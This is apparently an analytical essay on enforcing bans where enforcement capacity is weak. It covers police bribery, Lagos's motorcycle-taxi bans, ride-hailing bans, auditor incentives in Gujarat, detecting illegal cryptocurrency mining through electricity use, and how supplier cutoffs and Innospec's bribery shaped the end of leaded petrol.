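Paying officers a reward for each violation they report makes them less willing to take bribes, because they lose the reward if they take one. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that it also gives them a reason to frame innocent people. Punishing corruption more heavily can also do harm. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modelled a factory and its inspector and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. A likely reason is that the hope of a bribe gives inspectors a reason to look for violations. Mookherjee and Png still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

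In Kinshasa, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, traffic police managers organised the bribery themselves. *The Real State* found that 78 percent of the city's traffic police revenue came from bribes and the rest from fines. Most of the bribes came from a scheme in which managers gave officers at junctions a quota of drivers to bring to the station, where the managers demanded money. The researchers arranged for some quotas to be cut, and estimated from the results that the scheme caused 65 percent of traffic jams and almost all accidents at these officers' junctions. The scheme also seemed to increase false accusations more than true ones, so drivers had little reason to obey the traffic code. These officers were enforcing ordinary traffic law, but a ban on ride-hailing would give them another accusation to use against drivers.

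### Too many violators for the police to catch

On the street, a driver's chance of being caught falls as more drivers break the rule, because a given number of officers can stop only a limited number of vehicles. Becker's condition for compliance leaves out this effect because it treats the chance of detection as fixed.

Suppose a city's police can seize 300 motorcycles a week. Each rider earns $30 a week more than in the next best job and would lose a $1,000 motorcycle if caught. Riding is worthwhile if the weekly chance of seizure is below 3 percent, so the ban can hold only while there are fewer than 10,000 violators. With 5,000 riders on the road, each faces a 6 percent risk and does better to quit. If there are 40,000 riders and the police still seize 300 motorcycles a week, the risk falls to 0.75 percent and all of them do better to keep riding.

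So a government may succeed by concentrating its officers in a few districts and moving them on only after the number of riders there has fallen. A ban can also fail quickly, because each rider who returns slightly lowers the risk of seizure for the next. In practice the turning point is less sharp, since some riders earn more than others, and officers will struggle to find 300 motorcycles to seize once few are left.

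### Lagos: the companies left and the riders stayed

Lagos State has more people than most countries, so its bans are informative even though they are not national. Motorcycle taxis, which Nigerians call okada, are fast in a city where people often spend 30 hours a week in traffic. They also cause many injuries, and criminals use motorcycles for robberies.

On 27 January 2020 Lagos State announced a ban on motorcycle and tricycle taxis in six central areas from 1 February. The ban covered companies such as Gokada, MAX.ng and ORide, whose customers booked motorcycles by app. Until the announcement it was unclear whether these companies would be included, according to TechCabal's *ORide, MAX.ng, Gokada and others banned from major areas in Lagos* (2020).

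Gokada moved into deliveries and cut most of its staff, as Disrupt Africa's *Nigerian startup Gokada lays off 70% of workforce* (2020) reported. MAX.ng at first planned to add motorcycles and riders, according to WeeTracker's *Why This e-Hailing Company Is Expanding Its Fleet Of Bikes*, but it also switched to deliveries in Lagos and moved its passenger business to other Nigerian cities. ORide closed in July. Its owner blamed harsh business conditions and the pandemic, so the ban was probably not the only cause.

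More than a year after the ban began, informal riders were still working on the main roads. The Guardian Nigeria's *Okada riders rule Lagos roads as Sanwo-Olu’s ban grounds bike-hailing companies* reported them even around the state government's offices, beside signs prohibiting motorcycles. A spokesman for the task force that enforces the ban said of the app companies, "Nobody asked them to go."

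The companies had much more to lose than informal riders. MAX.ng had investors, an office and at least 1,000 branded motorcycles and tricycles, and it could not sensibly plan a business around having its vehicles seized. An informal rider has one motorcycle and, often, no comparable job to go to. Lagos therefore removed the operators it could most easily have regulated, since an app company knows who its riders are and has a record of every trip.

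In May 2022 Governor Babajide Sanwo-Olu announced a stricter ban in the same six areas, starting on 1 June. The state added four areas on 1 September, which extended the ban to 10 of its 20 local government areas, home to 53 percent of the population, according to Stears' *Will banning okadas make Lagos residents more secure?* Passengers as well as riders now risked three months in jail, a 50,000-naira fine or both, according to Peoples Gazette's *Lagos task force impounds 322 motorcycles; vows to prosecute passengers* (2022).

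Lagos State announced 85 percent compliance after three days. Nairametrics' *Lagos State Government destroys 2000 impounded motorcycles* (2022) repeated that figure and added that nobody had enforced the 2020 ban until then. But the task force was already reporting at least 250 seizures a week in 2021, so the 2020 ban failed despite considerable enforcement.

The task force seized 18,537 motorcycles in 2022 and crushed 17,980 of them, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *2022*, a report on its annual figures. It took only 156 riders and 122 passengers to a mobile court. That is about 119 seized motorcycles for every rider in court, so the state was punishing people almost entirely by destroying their property. Officers did not need to identify riders who had fled. Crushing also limits corruption, because nobody can sell a crushed motorcycle back to its owner, though an officer can still take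 a bribe before it reaches the yard.

| Period | Motorcycles the task force reported seizing |
|---|---|
| 2021 | at least 250 a week |
| 2022 | 18,537, an average of 356 a week |
| One week in March 2024 | 470 |
| One week in August 2025 | 668 |
| One week in June 2026 | 278 |

The single-week figures come from Peoples Gazette's *Lagos task force impounded 470 motorcycles in one week* (2024), Olisah's *Lagos impounds 668 Okada in one week as mob attacks government officials* (2025), and allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). They don't show a reliable trend, because the task force may publicise its busiest weeks. A high count could also mean either that officers worked harder or that there were more motorcycles to seize.

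The number of riders matters just as much, and it is very uncertain. *The Ban on Commercial Motorcycles (Okada) in Lagos Won't Last* (Agbetiloye, 2022) put the number of registered commercial motorcycles at about 37,000. If there were no others, the seizures of 2022 would have removed half of them in a year. But *Traffic jams are overwhelming Africa's biggest city*, published in The Conversation, said okada had given hundreds of thousands of people an income. At 278 seizures a week, a rider would lose a motorcycle about once every two and a half years if there were 37,000 riders, and once every 14 years if there were 200,000. The risk is higher for those who work only on banned roads, but many could earn back the price of a motorcycle long before losing it.

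The 2022 ban changed behaviour for a while. Motorcycle taxis disappeared from Ogba, a district in the north of the city, and people had to walk further. A rider called Samson moved to an area outside the ban but found far fewer customers there (Michigan Public, 2022). *Sanwo-Olu* (Ehigiator, 2025) reports that riders began returning to Ogba around the middle of 2024 and were fully back by early 2025. They scattered when they heard the task force was coming and went back to work when it left.

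A ban would break down this way if violators outnumbered the police, but that may not be the main reason here. Onyekachi Ike, a security expert Ehigiator interviewed, also blamed long waits for buses and the rising cost of living. Forbearance doesn't explain it well either, since the governor extended the ban six months before an election, which he won, and the task force has continued its raids.

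The ban also became harder to enforce because motorcycle deliveries remained legal. Ehigiator found that illegal taxi riders and robbers both wore couriers' jackets as a disguise. Others posed as soldiers or police, who are exempt. Officers could once spot a violation from across the road, but now they had to stop the motorcycle and question the rider.

Some of the riders were in Lagos because of bans elsewhere. The Conversation's *Nigeria’s okada motorcycles have a bad image, but banning them solves nothing* reports that many came from northern Nigeria, where authorities had banned motorcycles because insurgents and bandits used them in attacks. Neighbouring Ogun State has no ban, which makes the Lagos ban hard to enforce along their border.

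It is unclear whether the bans made the roads safer. The head of emergency services at an orthopaedic hospital in Lagos reported fewer motorcycle injuries just after the 2020 announcement, then more deaths, which he attributed to poor enforcement. He gave no figures. The Conversation's researchers found little evidence that traffic had improved. In their 2022 survey of more than 1,700 people in Lagos, about 72 percent disagreed that the ban was in the public interest.

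Lagos had provided few alternatives to motorcycle taxis. In 2021 the state launched 500 minibuses for short local trips and planned to have 5,000, but the researchers saw hardly any when they visited in April 2023. Giwa explained that the state had planned a total ban but settled for a partial one because its buses did not reach every district.

The ban remains in force. In July 2026 the task force reported seizing 309 motorcycles along the Lagos-Badagry Expressway, where riders had been paying tolls to the men outside the barracks (Agbo, 2026, *Lagos task force impounds 309 motorcycles*).

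### Taxi owners against passengers

Pressure for the okada ban came partly from middle-class residents, who appear to have lobbied for their districts to be included, probably because of the noise. Bans on ride-hailing apps more often begin with taxi owners, who have paid for permits or vehicles that meet official standards and lose money when private drivers offer the same service for less.

| Country | What the authorities did | What followed |
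|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | The transport ministry banned app-based rides in December 2015 and withdrew the ban within about a day | Rules for app-based cars from 2016, and for motorcycles in 2019 |
| Bangladesh | The road transport authority declared Uber illegal days after it launched in Dhaka in November 2016 | Guidelines in 2018 that let companies register |
| Nepal | Traffic police began fining app-based motorcyclists in January 2019, then stopped after a public outcry | Services continued while officials worked on rules |
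| Morocco | The authorities did not authorise Uber, which left in February 2018 | Some apps worked through licensed taxis, others without permission |
| Colombia | The competition regulator ordered Uber to stop in December 2019, after a taxi company sued | Uber left, returned within three weeks, and won on appeal in June 2020 |

Indonesia's ban collapsed before any officer had to enforce it. The ministry argued that the law did not recognise motorcycles as public transport. But Go-Jek, the largest motorcycle app, already had about 200,000 drivers, and President Joko Widodo publicly objected that people needed the service. In Lagos, each app company had roughly a thousand motorcycles when the state banned them. A company that grows quickly before the government acts gains a large group of drivers and passengers who will defend it.

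Taxi drivers continued to oppose ride-hailing apps after a ban failed. They blocked roads in central Jakarta in March 2016, and the Indonesian government went on to regulate app-based cars. Licensing helped taxi companies by raising their competitors' costs, and it gave the apps permission to operate. In Bangladesh, licensing did not bring all motorcycle taxi drivers under control. Many in Dhaka stopped using the apps and negotiated fares at the roadside, which saved them the company's commission and left no record of the trip.

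In Morocco, groups of taxi drivers sometimes followed cars they suspected of working for a ride-hailing app, surrounded them and called the police. Competitors have a strong motive to look for violations and know what to look for, so they can raise the chance of detection at no cost to the state. But they have no authority to stop anyone, and some of these confrontations became violent.

Colombia's order was directed at Uber itself, and the company complied on 1 February 2020. It returned that month with a new contract under which passengers rented a car with a driver, so the service was formally no longer a taxi service. A court order can stop a registered company faster than police can stop its drivers, but the company's lawyers can find a way around the order.

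### Making inspectors tell the truth

Two experiments in Gujarat, a state in western India, suggest that whether inspectors have a reason to report what they find matters more than how many inspections they carry out. Governments often respond to a failing ban by ordering more inspections. Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 factories. It requires some of the dirtier ones to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their pollution.

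Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, an honest auditor risked losing customers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it cost to do one properly. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the study found that 59 percent did.

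The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

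Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful at the factories assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest reduced theirs the most. The regulator already punished extreme polluters harshly, sometimes by having their electricity cut off, so these factories had good reason to clean up once they expected accurate reports. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not establish how much each contributed.

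In the other experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the regulator's own staff raise inspections to the legal minimum at a random set of factories. These factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for a violation, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The regulator had been visiting the factories it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of all factories less than once a year, so the extra visits went mostly to factories it had good reason to skip. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

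Lagos could copy some of this by rotating officers between junctions at random, so that they cannot build up regular arrangements with riders, and by sending undercover passengers to record which officers ask for money. It could also pay officers for accurate reports, as the researchers paid auditors, rather than for the number of vehicles they seize. This would avoid the incentive to accuse innocent people that Kinshasa's quotas gave officers.

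Checking a street officer's work is much harder than checking a factory auditor's, however. An engineer can repeat the auditor's measurement ten days later, but a motorcycle that an officer lets through is gone within minutes and leaves no trace. Even if every officer in Lagos were honest, there would be too few to stop most riders.

The Gujarat results probably apply better to app companies than to street police. A licensed company has an address and keeps a record of every trip, and an independent auditor could compare a sample of those records with what passengers report. Informal riders keep no such records, and the app companies no longer produced any once Lagos had driven them out of the passenger business.

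## Finding equipment by the power it draws: bans on cryptocurrency mining

Unlike motorcycle taxis, cryptocurrency mining machines stay in one building and draw power day and night, which the electricity company can measure. This should make mining one of the easier activities to ban. Several governments have tried, mostly during power shortages, but cheap electricity kept mining profitable for anyone willing to take the risk.

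### What a mining site gives away

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and receives new coins. A miner who makes more guesses per second wins more often, so serious miners fill racks with machines built for this one task and run them around the clock.

Nearly all the electricity that mining machines use turns into heat, which takes loud fans to remove. Most of the machines come from China, so customs officers elsewhere can look for them at the border. A mining site also needs an internet connection, but it sends too little data to stand out.

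The power that mining machines draw is much harder to hide than the machines themselves. Hadi Sefidmou, who leads Iran's oversight of mining, said a newer machine draws 2 to 3.5 kilowatts, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). At the upper figure, a site with 1,000 machines would draw 3.5 megawatts, or 2.52 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month. Kosovo's finance minister, Hekuran Murati, gave a figure for the average home equivalent to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Intensifies Hunt for Banned Crypto-Mining Machinery* (2022). At that rate, the site would use as much power as 4,200 homes in Kosovo. Iranian homes use less, so the site would match about 13,000 of them by Sefidmou's figures.

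### From the substation to the seizure

An electricity company can start by comparing the power that leaves a substation with the total on its customers' meters. Some power is always lost, because wires lose energy and some people steal it. Suppose 10,000 homes use 6 million kilowatt-hours a month and another 600,000 are normally lost. If 1,000 mining machines tap the line without a meter, losses rise to 3.1 million. Ten machines would raise them by only 4 percent, which could easily come from late meter readings.

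To find ten mining machines, an electricity company needs meters on the small transformers that each serve a street or two. On a transformer serving 100 homes, they would add 42 percent to the load. A company with little money may not have those meters, or the staff to read them.

Miners who have a meter are easier to find, because one 3.5-kilowatt machine running constantly raises a household's monthly electricity use from 600 kilowatt-hours to about five times that. Some Kuwaitis reportedly disconnected their home cooling so that they could run mining machines without exceeding their normal usage, according to Blockworks' *‘Cheapest country to mine bitcoin’ just banned the practice altogether*.

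Inspectors then visit the customers with unusually high use, since a bakery or a cold store can also use a lot of power. If they find miners, the electricity company can cut the supply without waiting for a court. But miners can reconnect a cable or move, so police usually seize the machines as well.

Kuwait's crackdown in April 2025 shows how well this method can work in a small area. The electricity ministry had identified about 100 homes used for mining in Al-Wafrah, in the far south, some of which were using up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. After police raided the area, its consumption fell by 55 percent according to Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025), or 60 percent according to Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025).

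Electricity use could fall that much only because few people live there. Even if all 100 homes were using 20 times the normal amount, the rest of the area can't have used more than about 1,500 ordinary homes would. The ministry's figure also covers only the first days after the raids, and some miners may have moved to other districts.

Kuwait's legal basis for acting against mining was unclear. Blockworks had reported an outright ban, but Reuters found that no Kuwaiti law specifically addressed mining. The interior ministry treated mining as an unlawful use of electricity, which gave police grounds to act whether or not a ban existed.

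### How many machines police have to seize

Reuters' *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to save electricity* (2022) reported that Kosovo banned mining on 4 January 2022, during its worst energy crisis in a decade. Four days later police seized 272 machines in Leposavic, a northern town. By 12 January they had seized nearly 430, according to RFE/RL's *Used To Free Electricity, Kosovo's Bitcoin Miners Are Now Facing Difficult Times* (2022).

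Much of the mining was in four northern municipalities with Serb majorities, which do not recognise Kosovo's government and had not paid for electricity since 1999. A miner there whom RFE/RL called Dragan said that investing €3,000 to €4,000 brought in about €300 a month. At that rate a machine takes 10 to 13 months to earn back its price, whereas the SIM box in the Gambian example took four days, so confiscation is a much more serious threat to a miner than to a SIM box operator. If losing the machine is the only penalty, mining stops being worthwhile once the risk of seizure passes 7.5 to 10 percent a month.

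Dragan had equipment worth €20,000 to €30,000 and said he was stopping because of the ban. Others had bought their machines on credit, so they would still owe the money after a raid.

Some people kept mining. The government extended the ban that August, according to ForkLog's *Kosovo extends ban on Bitcoin mining*, and in April 2023 police seized another 194 machines in the north. An adviser to the economy minister said seizures there were saving the state about €2 million a year in electricity, bne IntelliNews reported. That would buy roughly a year's electricity for 755 machines like those from Leposavic, at the lower of the import prices Murati gave. But the savings figure assumes that the seized machines would have run all year and that nobody replaced them.

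Iran has seized far more machines with less apparent effect. In March 2025 its state electricity company, Tavanir, said the authorities had seized more than 240,000 in three years and about 700,000 illegal ones were still running (Iran International, *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, 2025). That is about 6,700 seizures a month, or a monthly risk of roughly 1 percent for each machine. Iranian law also allows a fine of up to three times the equipment's value. If Iranian miners earned what Dragan did and always paid the maximum fine, the risk of seizure would still need to be about 2 percent a month to deter them.

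Tavanir pays up to 200 million tomans, about $2,300, for a tip about an illegal site. Neighbours also have reason to report sites because heavy mining lowers the voltage on the local line and can damage appliances. In July 2025, after residents complained about voltage drops, officials found 108 mining machines in an abandoned factory near Ahvaz.

Nobody knows how many mining machines Iran has. During an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, national demand fell by 2,400 megawatts, and Tavanir attributed this to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. Miners can't earn anything without a connection, so an outage would be expected to reduce their demand. But a war also closes offices and factories, so some of the fall probably had other causes.

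Tavanir also blamed miners for 15 to 20 percent of the country's power shortage, based on an estimate that they used about 2,000 megawatts. The head of the power plants' trade association had forecast a shortage of 25,000 megawatts, which would make the miners' share 8 percent. Officials have an incentive to choose the higher number, because illegal miners are a more convenient explanation for blackouts than a lack of power plants.

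Malaysian authorities target electricity theft rather than mining itself, and they seem better at detecting it than at following up with raids and arrests. According to DW, the national utility told parliament that between 2020 and August 2025 it had detected 13,827 premises where miners were using power illegally. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) says a deputy minister later reported 3,049 raids and 629 arrests from 2022 to May 2026. Police seem to have raided far fewer sites than the utility found, although the periods differ and the utility may have disconnected many of the sites that weren't raided. Police made about one arrest for every five raids.

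### Cheap power and protected owners

Subsidised electricity can account for a miner's entire profit. At the import prices Murati quoted, each machine seized in Leposavic would have used €220 to €440 of electricity a month. Paying that would have taken most or all of Dragan's €300 return. Blockworks cited an estimate that mining a bitcoin in 2022 cost $1,400 in Kuwait and more than $18,000 in Texas.

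Charging the full price for electricity would deter many miners without inspections. A rise of 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the owner of a 3.5-kilowatt machine $252 a month. It would also add $60 to the bill of a household using 600 kilowatt-hours, which few governments would risk during a crisis. A higher rate only for heavy users would spare most households, but miners could avoid it by spreading their machines across several homes. Neither change would affect people who bypass the meter or don't pay their bills.

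Iran's licensing system makes legal mining much more expensive than illegal mining, just as the termination charge makes legal phone call routes cost more than illegal ones. Ynet's *The black market drain* reports that licensed miners pay a tariff linked to the price of exported electricity, while illegal miners use household, farm or factory connections at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2021) reported that about 85 percent of Iranian mining was unlicensed that year.

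Iran's government has repeatedly ordered all miners to stop for a season when power was short, including in the summer of 2021. A second halt lasted until 6 March 2022 and was meant to free 209 megawatts, according to ITPro's *Kosovo bans cryptocurrency mining to avoid nation-wide energy blackouts*. Fortune reports that Iran's 50 licensed centres consumed the same amount, so officials evidently expected the saving to come from them. If the unlicensed 85 percent used power in proportion, they drew nearly 1,200 megawatts. The seasonal ban therefore reached the miners whose addresses the state already had, much as the Lagos motorcycle ban removed the app companies.

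Some Iranian miners may also have protection. The Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, had access to subsidised power and free electricity meant for public bodies, according to Middle East Forum's *How Iran’s Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*. The forum is an American advocacy group opposed to the Iranian government, and its paper describes the Guards' opportunity to mine without measuring any mining they did.

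The Iranian state has a motive to tolerate some illegal mining, since cryptocurrency can help it get around sanctions. In 2026 the United States accused Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, of processing hundreds of millions of dollars for the central bank and the Revolutionary Guards, according to The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). But a lack of manpower explains the weak enforcement at least as well. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* notes that the police are often pressed to do other work. In June 2026 the deputy energy minister was still complaining about illegal miners.

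### China cuts the supply

China had far more capacity to enforce a ban, and it did so through the electricity companies. On 21 May 2021 a committee of its State Council, or cabinet, promised to crack down on mining. Within a month the four provinces with about 90 percent of Chinese mining had issued their own orders. Sichuan told local electricity companies to stop supplying miners immediately.

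The usual measure of the result comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. A few large pools gave the centre their members' approximate locations, based on internet addresses, and the centre used these to estimate each country's share of world mining. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports that China's estimated share fell from 34.3 percent in June 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3 percent in September.

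The estimate depends on the participating pools, which have 32 to 38 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining power, being typical of the rest. It also depends on internet addresses showing where machines are, but miners can use a VPN to appear to be abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that its data placed 3 percent of world mining in Germany, although the Centre knew of no significant mining there.

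Chinese miners did switch off at first. The whole network's computing power fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's earlier share, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2021). Miners using VPNs to hide their location could not have caused that drop. The figures showing no mining in China in July and August are more doubtful. Cambridge considers it unlikely that so many miners found new hidden sites in a single month, and thinks many had been running behind foreign addresses.

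Its figures allow a rough estimate of how many. They imply that computing power outside China fell by about 12 percent from August to September, while the whole network grew. Miners abroad had little reason to switch off, so machines counted as foreign in August were probably counted as Chinese in September. That would account for nearly half of China's apparent comeback.

The same weakness affects the figures for Iran. Its share fell from 3.11 percent in August 2021 to 0.12 percent the following January, during the winter ban. Many Iranian miners had probably hidden their location rather than stopped, given how many machines the authorities later seized.

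Electricity data avoid this problem. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, compared power use in the four mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after the ban. Consumption in each mining province fell by an average of 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, about 5 percent. Across the four provinces, the fall was equivalent to switching off nearly 1.9 million 3.5-kilowatt machines. The result held after the researchers allowed for Covid lockdowns and the energy-saving targets the government was enforcing at the time.

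Their data run to July 2023, so the average includes almost two years in which some miners had returned. The ban clearly had a large effect, but Sichuan showed no fall. George and colleagues suggest that miners there may have connected directly to small dams, out of the regulators' sight, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban.

Much of the equipment went abroad. Chinese exports of mining machines and their parts to other mining countries rose 30 percent relative to exports of similar products, mainly because of sales to the United States. George and colleagues estimate that extra electricity use in American mining states offset 31 percent of the electricity saved in China.

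That may understate the displacement, because Cambridge's data show that mining also boomed in Kazakhstan, which had 18 percent of the world total by August 2021. Kazakhstan soon had power shortages of its own, and its government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones.

Mining has since grown again in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share at 14.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with Cambridge's series, because Hashrate Index combines data from pools with sales of machines and the software they run.

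The share also does not reflect growth in the whole network. China's estimated computing power in late 2025 was about 3.5 times its level in June 2021, though newer machines do more work with each unit of electricity. Sales figures also suggest a recovery. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, made 30.3 percent of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025).

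One miner told Reuters that Xinjiang, in the far west, had more electricity than it could send to other provinces. Some local governments had also built more data centres than they could fill. Officials in such places lose little by ignoring miners who buy spare power, so the return of mining looks more like officials tolerating miners than failing to find them.

### Large sites and small ones

Angola made cryptocurrency mining a crime in 2024, and the Chinese embassy warned its citizens about the law that year, according to The Citizen's *Interpol cracks down on illegal bitcoin miners and cyber crooks across Africa*. In 2025 the authorities shut 25 mining centres run by 60 Chinese nationals. They confiscated 45 illicit power stations, along with equipment worth more than $37 million, or about $1.5 million per site, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime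 and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025). A site that generates its own power can stay out of the electricity company's accounts, but its generators and foreign staff are hard to hide. Angola closed more sites in the summer of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Angolan Authorities Shut Illicit Crypto-Mining Sites in INTERPOL Sweep* (2026), so the law had not ended mining after two years.

Most of the sites that police find elsewhere are much smaller.

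| Operation | Sites | Machines seized | Machines per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leposavic, Kosovo, January 2022 | 1 | 272 | 272 |
| Near Ahvaz, Iran, July 2025 | 1 | 108 | 108 |
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 3,049 | 75,578 | 25 |
| Alborz province, Iran, March to June 2025 | 26 | 168 | 6 |

These averages probably overstate the size of a typical illegal site, because larger sites leave bigger gaps in the accounts and bother more neighbours, so they are more likely to be found. Small sites also take more work to police. At Alborz's average, officials would have to find more than 40 sites to remove as many machines as Kosovo's police seized in one raid. According to Cambridge, underground miners in China stayed hidden after the ban partly by running small sites scattered over a wide area.

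Small sites are safer for miners but cost more to run per machine, since a large site can spread the expense of cooling, repairs and wiring over more machines. In American mining states, George and colleagues found that the extra electricity use after China's ban came from industrial and commercial customers, while household use did not rise. At American prices, mining evidently pays mainly at industrial scale. In northern Kosovo, where power was free, Dragan could make money with a few machines on his balcony. A government that subsidises electricity therefore makes its own mining ban harder to enforce, because small sites, which are the hardest to find, become profitable.

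## When a few suppliers decide: leaded petrol and satellite internet

Police looking for mining machines in Kosovo and Iran had to find them one site at a time. If a technology depends on only a few makers or operators, a government may not have to find individual users, because they can't keep using it once those companies stop supplying them. A supplier cutoff is a restriction that the supplier carries out. The host state is the country where people use the technology, and the home state is the country where the supplier is based.

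A cutoff gets harder as the number of suppliers grows, since one holdout can take over the others' customers. If each supplier independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all of them stop is 73 percent with three suppliers and 4 percent with thirty. But having few suppliers helps a weak state only if they are willing to stop, and a company with no competitors may earn enough to spend heavily on keeping its market open.

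### How leaded petrol ended

Refineries began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop knocking, a vibration that can wreck engines. The exhaust caused heart disease in adults and damaged children's brains. Rich countries had mostly given up leaded petrol by 2002, but 117 countries still used it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. UNEP helped set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles (PCFV) in 2002, which brought together governments, campaigners and oil companies.

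Countries that refined no petrol had the easiest task. *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation for the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that they could order unleaded petrol and flush the old fuel out of their storage tanks. Unleaded petrol was cheaper and more widely available on the world market, which helped some countries do this within a few weeks.

Without lead, refineries needed another way to raise their petrol's octane, or resistance to knocking. Complex refineries could adjust their processes, while simple ones had fewer options and sometimes needed new equipment. Studies from the 1990s estimated the cost at 1 to 3 US cents a litre. According to UNEP, oil engineers in the partnership worked out individual solutions for African refineries. UNEP staff urged importing countries to buy on the world market if local producers refused to change.

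Decisions at a few refineries determined whether many countries got leaded or unleaded petrol. In PCFV's *Sub-Saharan Africa Lead Matrix* (2009), 17 of the 49 country entries refer to fuel from a neighbouring country or region. Botswana, Lesotho and Namibia depended on South Africa, which planned to stop using leaded petrol on 1 January 2006. The Central African Republic bought all its petrol from Cameroon, which had switched to unleaded in July 2004. Somalia's transitional government planned to ask private importers to bring in only unleaded petrol. These governments could eliminate most leaded petrol without inspecting filling stations.

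The region's success was slightly less complete than its reputation suggests. The same table dates Zambia's full phase-out to March 2007. More than three years after the West African refineries were due to switch, it still listed Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone only as expected to follow them.

Nobody stood to make much money by evading the ban. Selling leaded petrol illegally would have saved 3 cents a litre, or $900 on a 30,000-litre tanker, whereas the hypothetical SIM box in the Gambia would earn over $70,000 a month. Drivers had little reason to want lead, although many believed that unleaded petrol would damage older engines. The partnership published a study to show that it wouldn't. Newer cars needed unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean their exhaust.

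The partnership had spent only about $6 million on its lead campaign by 2011. It told officials about the health effects, which some had not known about, and used maps to show them that their country lagged behind its neighbours. How much the campaign sped up the phase-out is uncertain. The EPA evaluators assumed from the start that it had been effective, and 25 African countries had already declared in 2001 that they would phase out lead by 2005.

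### The last maker of the additive

Innospec, an American-owned company formerly called Octel, made the lead additive in England. By 2001 it was the "only major manufacturer", according to the appeal judgment in *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor* (Fulford, 2014). When Octel took over a competitor, the US Federal Trade Commission thought a new company was unlikely to enter the market in time to restore competition, because world demand was falling. Britain could have cut off most of the world's remaining supply by closing one factory.

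Innospec instead paid officials to keep buying. Indonesia had planned to stop using leaded petrol in 2000. Peeples (2014) quotes an internal company note recording Innospec sales there of 28,390 tons, worth $277 million, since the start of that year. In Iraq, Innospec paid officials $150,000 in 2006 to ensure refineries could not use a competing additive, according to the US Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*.

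The SEC (2010), the American financial regulator, alleged that Innospec had paid about $6.3 million in bribes in the two countries since 2000 and made about $60 million in profit on the contracts. The English judge who sentenced its executives called Indonesia's delay in switching to unleaded petrol "a direct consequence of the actions of the company", but accepted that the switch could not have happened overnight (*Supersize me*, 2014, a legal blog post that reproduces his remarks).

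Innospec pleaded guilty in the United States and Britain in March 2010. English courts also convicted four executives, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. Three received prison terms, which ranged from 18 months to three years after appeal, and the fourth received a suspended sentence. An Indonesian court gave a former director of the state oil company five years for taking the bribes, and the former owner of Innospec's local agent received three years for paying them.

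The company agreed to pay the American and British authorities $40.2 million. That was only two-thirds of its profit on the contracts, because the authorities took account of its weak finances. On these figures the company still made money from the bribery, although some of its executives went to prison.

Both home states punished the bribery but allowed the sales to continue. Britain had banned leaded petrol for its own drivers in 2000. Innospec later told shareholders that it hoped to stop selling the additive for cars by the end of 2012, but AVweb's *Avgas Safe* reports that the company missed that target. Six countries, including Afghanistan, Algeria and Yemen, still allowed leaded petrol. Innospec said it was timing its exit to suit its customers' switch to unleaded petrol.

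Innospec left the business in June 2020, only after nearly all its customers had stopped buying. Company figures collected in O'Brien's *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report* show that sales fell from $33.7 million in 2018 to $21 million in 2019, when the business made a small loss, and then to nothing. In September 2020 Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol, announced that its state oil company would stop making it. Filling stations there had stopped selling it by July 2021. Innospec's exit may have forced Algeria's decision, or Algeria's plans may have prompted the exit.

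Leaded petrol was easier to end because there were few refineries and fuel importers, but the near-monopoly in the additive helped to prolong its use.

### Paint from many small firms

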